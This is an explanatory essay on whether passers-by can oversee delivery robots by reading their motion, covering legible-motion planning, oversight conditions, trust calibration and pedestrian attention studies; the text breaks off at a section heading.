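# Can bystanders oversee robots by reading their behaviour?

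## What a passer-by would need in order to oversee a robot

Delivery robots and driverless cars share streets with people who are not their customers or operators and have no training with them. Engineers can make these machines easier to read by having them slow down early, veer visibly to one side, or signal their next move with lights, text or sounds. Researchers in human–robot interaction have worked on this for more than a decade, mostly to help people and robots get past each other smoothly. Being able to read a robot might also let people catch its mistakes and correct them on the spot, which is a more demanding goal. But readability might instead mainly lead people to trust robots, sometimes more than the robots' reliability justifies.

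On October 22, 2025, Conor Shannon was cycling home from work along Varick Street in Jersey City, New Jersey, when a delivery robot entered the bike lane in front of him. He flew over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*. Another resident, Sarah Ahern, saw the robot pull into the street directly in his path. In News 12 New York's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026), she recalls that it was "very quick to blink its eyes" and then tried to turn and finish its delivery. Ahern blocked the robot with her leg and took photographs before it drove on. Avride, which made the robot, declined to comment on the crash itself.

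Ahern came about as close to overseeing a robot as a stranger on the pavement can. She saw the error, understood it and physically intervened. But she did so after the collision, and could delay only the robot's departure.

On an ordinary day, people coordinate with robots by adjusting their own movement to the robot's, which is much easier than overseeing it. Oversight means detecting that the robot is doing something wrong and being able to change what it does in time. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, recorded about 12 hours of video of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. In one clip, two people walking side by side fall into single file and squeeze past a lamppost so that a robot can get by. In another, a pedestrian caught between a robot and a post twists sideways and lifts a bag out of the way.

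People can coordinate smoothly around a robot that is doing something it shouldn't. If it stops in the middle of a narrow pavement and everyone walks around it, foot traffic keeps moving but the robot's behaviour doesn't change. So an experiment that finds people pass a robot more smoothly does not establish whether they can oversee it.

### Where the robots are in 2026

Serve Robotics, a Los Angeles company, had more than 2,000 pavement robots in the United States by August 2026 and operated in eight large cities (the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市*, 2026). In March, Philadelphia became the 12th city with autonomous Uber Eats deliveries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Avride supplies the robots there. Serve and its competitor Coco Robotics together operate about 100 robots in Chicago (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists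 say*). Serve has since expanded into South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*).

In Britain, the food platform Deliveroo plans to launch its first robots in London's Canary Wharf in October 2026, followed by Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees, Nottingham and Trafford (Browning, 2026, *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*).

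These counts are incomplete, partly because companies can keep them private. Avride added robots in Arlington, Virginia, within three months of starting there but declined to say how many, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026).

Driverless cars are even harder to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was arriving in Philadelphia at about the same time as the delivery robots. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for walking and cycling, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and needed human help. If that figure is right, the city had at least that many a year ago.

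### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander here means a person who happens to be near a robot, is not its user or operator, and has had no training with it. Researchers also use the term "incidentally copresent person", or InCoP. Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020), in *Deadline extended*, a call for workshop papers, used it for people who find themselves near a robot without seeking to interact with it. She and her co-organisers called this group "often-forgotten" because most experiments had studied users in laboratories.

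Both words have critics. Pelikan and colleagues point out that people on the street are "incidental" only from the designer's point of view. Their recordings include a window cleaner who stops work to let a robot through and a restaurant worker who pulls in a trolley to make room for one. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) goes further and maps the positions people can occupy around a public robot into three settings, which are the service itself, street life, and public debate. A window cleaner who meets the same robots every morning will learn how they behave, so a bystander without training may still have considerable experience.

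What sets bystanders apart from everyone else around the machine is their combination of knowledge, duty and authority:

| Role | Knowledge | Duty to watch | Authority over the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User, such as a customer | Progress of the order, through an app | None | Can unlock the lid and take the goods |
| Safety driver, who sits in a self-driving car during testing | Training on the car and its limits | Yes, as a job | Brake and steering wheel |
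| Remote operator, who watches or steers from a distance | Camera views and the machine's status | Yes, as a job | Commands sent over a network |
| Bystander | The street in front of them | None | None that the company has granted |

The bottom row is weak almost everywhere, but the bystander has the advantage of being there. A remote operator depends on cameras and a connection, and may not be watching when something goes wrong. According to NJDOT BPRC, Avride says its robots do not need continuous oversight. Without it, a stranger may well be the only person able to see an error as it happens.

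### What a robot's behaviour can reveal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguished two properties of motion that people tend to confuse. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

They compare this to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result. In a diary they use their usual handwriting, and a friend who opened the diary would expect that.

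In Dragan and Srinivasa's main example, a robot hand reaches for a green object that stands near a red one. The direct reach is predictable, but early in the movement the hand could be going for either object. If the hand swings wide, away from the red object, the goal becomes clear much sooner, though the path looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal. A pavement robot could similarly move to one side well before it meets an oncoming walker. They also give a formula that lets a robot plan such paths, which are somewhat less efficient.

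Motion cues are information carried by a robot's movement, such as braking, veering or edging forward. Robots give off these cues whether or not anyone designed them, and some are baffling. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a robot that stopped abruptly while driving over markings on the ground, with no obstruction visible from the street, and the pedestrian behind it nearly tripped.

An external signal, which the literature calls an external human-machine interface (eHMI), is a light, text, symbol or sound that designers add to a machine for people outside it. A status signal shows what mode the machine is in, such as self-driving, and an intent signal shows what it will do next, such as yield. Many devices on real robots fit neither description. The blinking orange flag on the robots in Milton Keynes does little more than make a knee-high machine easier to spot. It is unclear what a stranger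 should have concluded from the blinking eyes in Jersey City.

### Four conditions and five steps

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions an overseer must meet for human supervision of an AI system to reduce risk.

The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone whose only option is a stop button that doesn't work. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. On this account, someone who slams a stop button by reflex still has self-control, but someone whose mind has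 drifted during a long, dull monitoring shift does not. The overseer also needs fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they had designated overseers in mind. Their list of things that help includes training, expertise, sensible job design and accountability. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on Sterz and colleagues' four conditions and adds ideas from the psychology of work, such as whether overseers identify with their role, which a passer-by doesn't have. Time pressure, which Sterz and colleagues count as an obstacle, is the item on their list that applies most directly to passers-by.

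On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A company that equipped strangers to oversee its robots would therefore also make them partly responsible for the outcome, without asking them. If the means of control were only for show, the strangers would not really be responsible. Participants in *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, seem to have felt something similar. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

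For a passer-by, the four conditions amount to five steps: noticing the robot, inferring what it is about to do, judging that this is wrong, acting, and being obeyed in time. The first three make up epistemic access. Acting takes self-control and fitting intentions, and causal power determines whether the action changes anything.

Oversight fails if any step fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a passer-by has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, given success at the steps before it. The chance of succeeding at all five is then about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the robot's motion were so legible that the inference step always succeeded, the overall chance would still rise only to about 41%. More witnesses improve the odds, but their failures are not independent. For example, if a robot has no way of responding to strangers, fifty of them can do no more than one, except by getting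 in its way.

A witness also has little time. The Jersey City robots have a top speed of five miles per hour, about 2.2 metres per second. If a robot moving at that speed is two metres from a bike lane, a witness has less than a second to complete all five steps before the robot enters it.

### Knowing the goal and knowing that something is wrong

Legible motion helps a passer-by infer the robot's goal. To judge the robot's action, the passer-by needs other information, and how much of it is available depends on the kind of error.

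Bystanders are well placed, perhaps better than the software, to recognise when a robot breaks a rule that people know and can see. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that hesitated in front of police tape in September 2022 and then drove into a crime scene. Once the robot was moving, anyone could see where it was going. The action was wrong because of what the tape meant, which any adult on the street would have known. A robot in Philadelphia made the same kind of error in May 2026 when it entered a crosswalk against a stop signal and then collided with a truck.

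A failure to detect someone is much harder to spot from outside. Take a robot that is about to cross a bike lane as a cyclist approaches. If its sensors have picked up the cyclist and its planner has calculated that there is room to cross, it drives forward. If its sensors have missed the cyclist, it also drives forward. The goal is the same in both cases and the path may be too, so a witness who reads the goal correctly has learned nothing about which case this is. The difference shows only when the robot ought to brake and doesn't. (Whether the Jersey City robot failed to detect Shannon is an open question.)

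The theory of legible motion doesn't cover this kind of error. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently towards some goal, compares the possible goals in the scene and picks the one that best explains the movement so far. Failing to detect the cyclist isn't a goal, so the robot can't convey it by exaggerating its path. Assuming efficiency might even do harm, by leading people to see a purpose in a movement that is simply a mistake. Designers can't fix this by having the robot announce what it has missed, because the announcement would rely on sensor data that doesn't include the missed object.

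Displaying doubt is more promising, since a robot's software can often estimate its own uncertainty. Motion alone conveys doubt poorly. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure, and a passer-by has no obvious way to tell which. Yu and colleagues built a robot with a pair of lenses that flipped open when it faced an ambiguous obstacle, so that anyone who bent down could see the problem on a screen and offer advice. During the first days of the trial, most people walked past without paying it much attention. Such a display can help only with errors that the software registers as doubtful, so the lenses would stay shut if the system missed a cyclist with full confidence.

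### Trust that matches the robot

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides without fully determining it. In one of the review's examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

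Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. A pedestrian's calibrated trust would depend on how reliable the robot is in each situation, so it might be high on an empty pavement and lower where the robot has to cross a lane of bicycles. Over-reliance is acting on a robot's signal without checking it against other evidence, such as stepping off the kerb because a car signals that it will yield, without checking whether it is slowing down.

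The definition fits bystanders a little awkwardly. A ship's crew uses the automation to get somewhere, whereas a pedestrian mostly wants the robot not to hit them. But the pedestrian depends on the robot for that, so trust still matters. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the robot in its setting. External signals can change trust without changing trustworthiness. If a friendly display raises trust equally in a working robot and a faulty one, people will get past the working robot more easily but will be slower to suspect the faulty one.

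Passers-by get very little of the experience that is supposed to correct such errors. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where large differences in what the automation can do produce only small differences in trust. Someone who sees each robot for a few seconds, nearly always while it is working properly, is likely to have this problem. Serve Robotics told CBS News in the spring of 2026 that its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. If failures are that rare, hardly anyone on the street will have learned to recognise the start of one.

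Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other things, and that they are then most likely to miss its errors. Robots had been driving around Jersey City for about eight months when Shannon was hurt. "I didn't think anything of them at the time," he told Newsweek.

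## How a robot's motion can be planned to reveal its goal, and what that costs

Planning motion that people can read requires a model of how they read it. Most work since 2013 builds on the model in Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Its central assumption, that people expect efficient movement towards a goal, comes from psychology. Psychologists have found that infants of six and a half months expect this of humanoid robots as well as of people.

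### From a path to a guess

Imagine someone watching a robot that could be heading for any of several places. In the model, the observer knows the list of possible goals and has some measure of cost, such as the length of the path. For each goal, the observer considers how large a detour the robot has made if that is where it is going:

detour = (cost of the path so far) + (lowest cost from here to the goal) − (lowest cost from the start to the goal)

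A robot that has moved with perfect efficiency towards a goal has made no detour. Detours are possible in the model, but they become exponentially less likely as they get longer. Bayes' rule then converts the likelihood of the path under each goal into a probability for each goal:

P(goal | path so far) = P(goal) × exp(−detour) ÷ Z

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. Z is the sum of P(goal) × exp(−detour) over every goal on the list, so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Strictly, the calculation should cover every way the robot could finish its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa use only the cheapest way, which is a good approximation for simple costs and much faster to compute.)

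The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

They suggest, for example, the weighting f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The first half of the movement then counts for three quarters of the score, so a path that reveals the goal only at the end scores badly.

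Predictability concerns the reverse inference, from goal to path. It corresponds to the likelihood, P(path | goal), whereas legibility corresponds to the posterior, P(goal | path). A path's predictability score is exp(−total cost), so the lowest-cost path to the goal is the most predictable. The most predictable path and the most legible path differ when goals are close together, as with the red and green objects.

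To find a legible path, the planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly shifts it in whichever direction raises the legibility score. The resulting paths swing away from the wrong goal, which makes the intended goal clearer. Animators have long exaggerated movements for the same reason, but the planner has no explicit rule for exaggeration.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) and is heading for a goal at (1,4), but could also be heading for one at (−1,4), with distances in metres. The observer thinks both goals equally likely at first and expects the robot to prefer shorter paths. The observer's sensitivity to path length is 1, so each metre of detour multiplies the likelihood of a path by about 0.37.

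Halfway along the straight path, the robot is at (0.5, 2). If it is going right, it has made no detour. If it is going left, it has travelled 2.06 metres and has 2.50 metres to go, a total of 4.56 metres. The direct route is 4.12 metres, so the detour is 0.44 metres. The probability of the right-hand goal is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.44)), or 0.61, so the observer can guess the goal only a little better than chance.

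The table compares this with two paths that swing out to the right and then head straight for the goal.

| Path passes through | Length | Extra length | Probability of the right-hand goal at that point | Likelihood of the whole path, relative to the straight one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5,2) | 4.12 m | none | 0.61 | 1 |
| (1,2) | 4.24 m | 2.7% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| (2,2) | 5.06 m | 23% | 0.80 | 0.39 |

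The first small swing adds 11 centimetres to the path and 9 percentage points to the probability. Going on to (2,2) adds another 83 centimetres for about 10 more points, so each extra centimetre adds roughly a sixth as much as in the first swing. Larger swings add very little beyond that. A path through (10,2) is almost five times as long as the straight one and raises the probability to 0.88. That is the maximum for this observer, because the goals are only two metres apart and the detours can't differ by more than that.

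These figures depend heavily on the observer's sensitivity to detours. Someone twice as sensitive would put the three probabilities at 0.71, 0.84 and 0.94, and a robot has no way to determine how sensitive a passing stranger is.

For a pavement robot, the extra time a legible path takes may matter less than its other drawbacks. At the Jersey City robots' top speed, the widest path in the table adds less than half a second. But it also needs a metre and a half of free space to the side, which many pavements don't have. Swinging wide can also bring a robot closer to obstacles, which on a street could include people. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much nearer to an obstacle than people would expect, because moving to that side distinguishes the two goals.

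### Do people read motion this way?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online. The videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human (with the head cropped out so that the eyes couldn't reveal the target) reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants had to stop the video as soon as they knew which object was the target. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would give 2.5. The legible paths helped, but the effect was small, as the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

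Other participants drew the path they expected before seeing the video, then rated how well the actual path matched. They mostly expected the dot to move in a straight line, as the model assumes, but they disagreed about HERB. The researchers then asked five local people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support.

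This is a problem for the theory because the calculation assumes that the observer and the planner share a cost function. It may be less serious for delivery robots, since a box on wheels has fewer ways to move than a two-armed robot, which makes it more like the dot.

### How much exaggeration is too much

The legibility score does not penalise strange paths. The cost of the path so far is part of the detour for every goal on the list, so it cancels out when the observer compares them, and only the robot's current position matters. If the robot drove in three circles and returned to where it had been, the beliefs of the observer in the model would not change. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with the cost they used, which is based on squared speed, the planner can keep pushing the path outwards without limit.

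A real observer would start to wonder whether the robot was broken. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a cap on the total cost of the path. They call the paths under the cap a "trust region", meaning the region in which the model itself can be trusted. (It has nothing to do with people's trust in the robot.)

A later experiment tested where to set the cap. People watched slow, 28-second videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. The dot took either the straight path or one of six exaggerated paths, with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Across 297 usable responses, the effect was much larger than in the first experiment. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off.

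Scores didn't fall at the highest caps, although the researchers had expected them to. But at 320, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, as if the middle of the movement had confused them. So the researchers ran a follow-up in which 90 people saw only the first half of the movement, then guessed and rated their confidence. Participants were more confident at 40 than with either the straight path or the path at 320. (The published p-value for the comparison between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which must be a misprint, since the reported t-statistic of 2.43 gives about 0.02.) People who saw the most exaggerated path were also significantly more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

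That last result is the closest these experiments come to an observer suspecting a fault, and it was a false alarm, because the dot was going where it was supposed to go.

Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes the cap as a substitute for a fuller calculation in which the observer also considers that the robot might be doing "something else". In the worked example, suppose the observer adds this third possibility with a fixed weight of 0.1, however odd the path is, compared with a weight of 1 for a perfectly efficient path to a goal. The probability of the right-hand goal is then 0.57 on the straight path, 0.65 through (1,2) and 0.66 through (2,2). If the path swings out as far as (3,2), the probability drops to 0.45, and "something else" becomes the most likely explanation, just ahead of the true goal.

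Exaggeration has a drawback here even when it works. Of the four paths, the one through (2,2) leads the observer to give the true goal its highest probability, but it also raises the probability of "something else" to 0.17, from 0.06 on the straight path. People who live among robots that exaggerate all day would presumably learn to ignore strange movement, which is one of the few outward signs that a robot has gone wrong.

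### Working beside a legible robot

Guessing a robot's goal from a video is very different from working with the robot in person. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot called HERB. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One moved legibly, one predictably, and one "functionally", meaning it reached the cup without hitting anything but took no account of the person watching. The researchers deliberately picked hard-to-read examples of functional motion and made all the movements last equally long.

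The comparison depended on the third order, when the remaining cups stood close together. People identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster, but the time to complete the order didn't improve significantly (p = 0.27). In the recordings, some participants who had guessed early hesitated and looked back at the arm to make sure.

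That glance back is the study's most encouraging finding for oversight, because the participants were checking a cue against further evidence. But checking also used up part of the time the cue had saved, so an employer or robot company that wanted the full gain in speed would need people to stop checking.

The study also measured trust, with items such as whether the robot did the right thing at the right time. Ratings were significantly lower for functional motion than for predictable or legible motion. Legible motion scored slightly higher than predictable motion, but the difference wasn't significant, so the study doesn't establish that exaggeration raises trust. It does suggest that ease of reading affects trust, since people trusted the robot less when they couldn't follow its motion, even though all three versions did the same job. None of the versions was designed to make mistakes,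 so the study can't show whether people would also have trusted a legible robot that kept fetching the wrong cup.

Some participants' comments suggest how a stranger might interpret a faulty robot. The functional paths came from a planner that searches for a route partly at random, so their twists had no purpose. People still saw purpose in them, thinking that the robot was searching before it chose a cup or that it had its own agenda. One complained of being tricked. A couple of participants rated this version the most intelligent of the three. Most participants were surprisingly comfortable working next to the erratic arm, and Dragan suggests that being in a laboratory may have led them to trust it too much.

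Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some said the direct path was inefficient or headed for the wrong cup at first, though it never headed for the wrong cup. In a follow-up without a shared task, 70% of people correctly identified the predictable motion. When people need to know what a robot is doing, they seem to come to regard whatever helped them as normal. A pedestrian who gets past a robot easily might likewise conclude that it behaved properly.

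### When a straight path does as well

Several experiments have found no advantage for exaggerated paths, or even a disadvantage.

In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had 30 people each watch from nearby as a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, made 150 reaches towards a row of 15 cups. During each reach, they turned a pointer towards the cup they expected it to reach for. They were quickest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at its target throughout. An exaggerated curve with a pointing hand came second, although the gap was not statistically significant. A straight path with the hand pointing downwards did worse than either, so the direction of the hand seems to have mattered more than the shape of the path.

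Zhao and colleagues suggest that the crowded table was the cause, and the model supports this explanation. If the worked example has a third goal at (3,4), the true goal has a neighbour on each side. The straight path then gives the true goal a probability of 0.41 at the halfway point. The path through (2,2) gives it only 0.27, and the observer thinks the robot is probably going to the new goal (0.66), because moving away from one neighbour brings the robot closer to the other. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner avoids this problem by returning the straight path for a goal in the middle.

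Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, found that exaggerating a reach can make its goal harder to guess when there are only two objects. They asked 14 people to reach for a bottle and make it as clear as possible which bottle they meant. The participants hardly exaggerated, but they moved more slowly, opened their hands earlier and often changed their grasp. (Two people in the pilot did exaggerate noticeably, but they already knew the research.) Then 30 other people watched videos of a simulated arm that used various combinations of these cues, including exaggeration. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed before a correct guess, so lower is better. The arm scored 0.53 without any cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone and 0.44 with all four cues. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the flat, single-viewpoint video made the exaggerated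 path hard to interpret.

Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several planning methods and found that the best one depended on the arm's design and on the measure of success. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared scores from different models of legibility with human judgements of the same paths. Most models matched these judgements fairly well, but none captured everything that made a path readable to people.

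None of this refutes the idea that exaggerating a robot's motion can reveal its goal. Exaggeration helps most in an open scene with two goals close together, as the model predicts. It needs more care in clutter, but *Through the Clutter* reports a significant improvement from a planner designed for crowded scenes, based on the judgments of people standing near Baxter robots.

On a pavement, exaggerating its path helps a robot reveal its goal in some situations but not in others. When a robot meets an oncoming walker, the main question is whether it will pass on the left or the right, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the original method to this choice. When a robot in a corridor will leave by one end or the other, it has no need to exaggerate, because the efficient path to one end leads away from the other. *Intent Representation and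 Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) points out that the most predictable path is then also the most legible.

### Learning legible motion from examples

The original planner needs an explicit formula for cost, and the calculation becomes hard for robots with many joints that must avoid obstacles. Newer methods learn from example paths instead. Many use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a path.

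Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, generated a wide variety of curved paths and ranked them by how clearly each one indicated its goal. They then trained a model that takes the desired rank as an input. The result works like a dial. At 1 the path is as legible as possible, at 0 it is the predictable one, and at −1 it is as ambiguous as possible. At the legible end it matched the best earlier method. (The ambiguous end has its own uses, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* plans paths that some observers can read and others can't.)

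A robot with such a dial still needs a rule for setting it. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) have the robot exaggerate its motion only when the scene is ambiguous, and otherwise take an efficient path. Their software draws an ellipse around the stretch between the robot and its goal, and treats the scene as ambiguous if another possible goal falls inside. They scored efficiency from 0, the worst of the training examples, to 1, the best. In ambiguous navigation scenes, an ordinary diffusion model scored 0.77, their selective method 0.47, and an earlier method that always exaggerates 0.02. In unambiguous scenes, the selective method scored 0.85 and the ordinary model 0.61.

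The drawbacks of legible motion are therefore still considerable where there is ambiguity, but mostly avoidable elsewhere. How much legible motion helps people is unknown, since neither group tested its method on human observers. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues measured legibility as distance from the wrong goal, which is a reasonable proxy when there are two goals in an empty room. Their system also took about five seconds to compute a path, and a delivery robot at full speed would travel 11 metres in that time.

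Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, come closer to something a person could use for oversight. They worked on robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, while the robot estimates the user's goal and helps move the arm towards it. The user can't see this estimate, and if a cup and a packet of tissues are in nearly the same direction, the arm's path looks the same whether the estimate is right or wrong. Liu and colleagues changed the help so that each small movement would be much more likely under the estimated goal than under any other. The motion thus shows the robot's estimate of the user's goal, whereas earlier legible motion showed the robot's own goal.

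In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two goals the robot had inferred. With ordinary help, people were right in 54% of trials, hardly better than chance. They were right in 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility, although some found the strong version too pushy. When 15 people used a real robot arm, legible help reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the task 12% longer, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

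These users could see what the robot believed, compare it with what they wanted, and correct it with a control in their hand. A bystander usually has nothing to compare the robot's belief with and no way to correct it. Even with users, Liu and colleagues didn't test the most important case, in which the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that a clear, forceful movement towards the wrong object might be harder for the user to ignore. The error would be easier to see, but the robot would also be pushing harder to complete it.

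### What the observer has to know already

The newer methods change how a robot finds a legible path, but they keep most of the assumptions about the person watching.

Early planners assumed that the observer sees the whole movement, as Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*. Planners also assume that the observer has the right idea of efficiency, which five people couldn't agree on for the robot HERB. Dragan tried teaching people how a robot moves by showing them examples, which a passer-by wouldn't get. The examples helped when the motion was fairly natural, but much less when it wasn't.

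The observer also needs a short list of possible goals that includes the true one. For a robot arm, the list is the objects on the table. A delivery robot could be going to any door in the neighbourhood, so a legible path can at best show what it will do in the next few metres, such as which side it will pass on or whether it will enter the road.

Finally, the planner treats the robot's goal as fixed and correct. If the goal is mistaken, legible motion could help by revealing it. A robot that veered early and clearly towards police tape would give people more time to get in its way. But people need more evidence to recognise a goal they think unlikely, and most people think a robot is unlikely to have a mistaken goal. In the worked example, if the right-hand goal is somewhere no sensible robot would go and the observer gives it a probability of only 10% at the start, that rises to 15% halfway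 along the straight path. Even on the path through (2,2), it is only 30%.

The list doesn't include a malfunction. Adding "something else" as a possibility, as in the calculation above, only partly solves this, because the observer becomes suspicious only when the path is inefficient for every goal. A robot that fails to detect a cyclist keeps to its efficient path, so the probability the observer gives to "something else" stays at 6%, lower than for any of the exaggerated paths a working robot might take.

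## What pedestrians notice and infer while they are moving

Pedestrians often don't look at a robot at all, whereas the observer in the original model of legible motion stands still, sees the robot's whole path and watches it throughout. Most people walked past the robot with the flip-open lenses without looking at it, and Yu and colleagues found that adding an animated flagpole didn't significantly increase the attention the robot got. Most of those who did notice it turned their heads to keep it in sight and walked on without slowing down.

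### Seeing the robot from one side

Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner that accounts for the observer's viewpoint. It projects the robot's path and possible goals onto a flat image, like a photograph taken from where the person is, and measures detours within that image. Suppose a robot is reaching for the farther of two bottles while someone watches from the side. Swinging the hand away from the viewer would be hard to see, but the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner lifts the hand instead. The new path is no less efficient than the old one, although it would be less clear to an observer who could see everything.

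This was tested online with a simulated robot arm seen from two angles. People guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the planner took their viewpoint into account, and 20% when it didn't. The paper's illustrations show two bottles, and if this test also had two, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, more often than people were in either case. So exaggerated motion that is clear from one position may mislead people standing somewhere else.

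The planner can also allow for objects that block people's view of the robot. Exaggerating its movement achieves nothing while the robot is hidden, so it goes straight there and exaggerates only where people can see it. Someone looking down at a phone will probably miss the exaggeration too, but the robot can't predict when they will look up.

Several people on a street may be watching a robot from different places. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), showed 300 online participants videos of a robot waiter from each of five seats at a restaurant table. Participants moved a slider to show whether they thought the robot was coming to their table or another. The robot's path planner favoured movements in the part of the room that a chosen diner could see. For the seat with the worst view, this raised the share of the journey in view from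 25% to about 44%, and people in that seat were sure of the robot's goal for longer before it arrived. People in seats with a good view gained little or nothing. When the robot was going to the other table, a path planned for one diner was often less clear to the rest.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, proposed choosing the motion that is clearest on average across a group of observers. That is reasonable for a team sharing a task, but an average can hide one person who can't read the robot at all. On a street, that person may be the one in danger or the one best placed to spot a mistake. A robot that shaped its path for an approaching cyclist would not be doing so for a witness on the pavement, such as Sarah Ahern in Jersey City.

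Taylor and her co-authors also found evidence against the model's central assumption. The model works from the robot's position, so it counts a robot nearer the right table as clear even if the robot is facing the wrong way. When asked how they had worked out where the robot was going, participants mentioned its direction of movement 158 times and its eyes or gaze 92 times. They mentioned distance from the tables, which is closest to what the model uses, only 63 times. Participants often complained about sudden turns, and some of the paths planned for a particular seat caused more moments of confusion than the ordinary legible path did.

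### A distracted observer in the model

Studies cited in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) estimate that between 12% and 45% of pedestrians are distracted while walking in public.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (September 2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, represent inattention with a parameter, λ:

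P(goal | path so far) = exp(−cost ÷ λ) ÷ Z

Here the cost is that of reaching the goal given the path so far, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger λ brings the observer's probabilities for the different goals closer together. In the earlier example, where λ was 1, swinging out through (2,2) raised the probability of the right-hand goal from 0.61 to 0.80. With a λ of 4, the same swing raises it only from 0.53 to 0.58. As λ grows without limit, the observer comes to consider every goal equally likely, whatever the robot does.

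This pedestrian sees the whole movement but draws only weak conclusions from it. Someone reading a message, by contrast, may see nothing for several seconds and then learn a lot from one glance.

*Safe and Efficient Navigation* more cautiously treats a distracted person as unlikely to notice the robot or move out of its way, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. It estimates from people's posture whether they are distracted and leaves more room around those who are. This should make collisions less likely, but the design no longer relies on distracted pedestrians to notice anything, including the robot's mistakes.

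### Meeting a robot in a hallway

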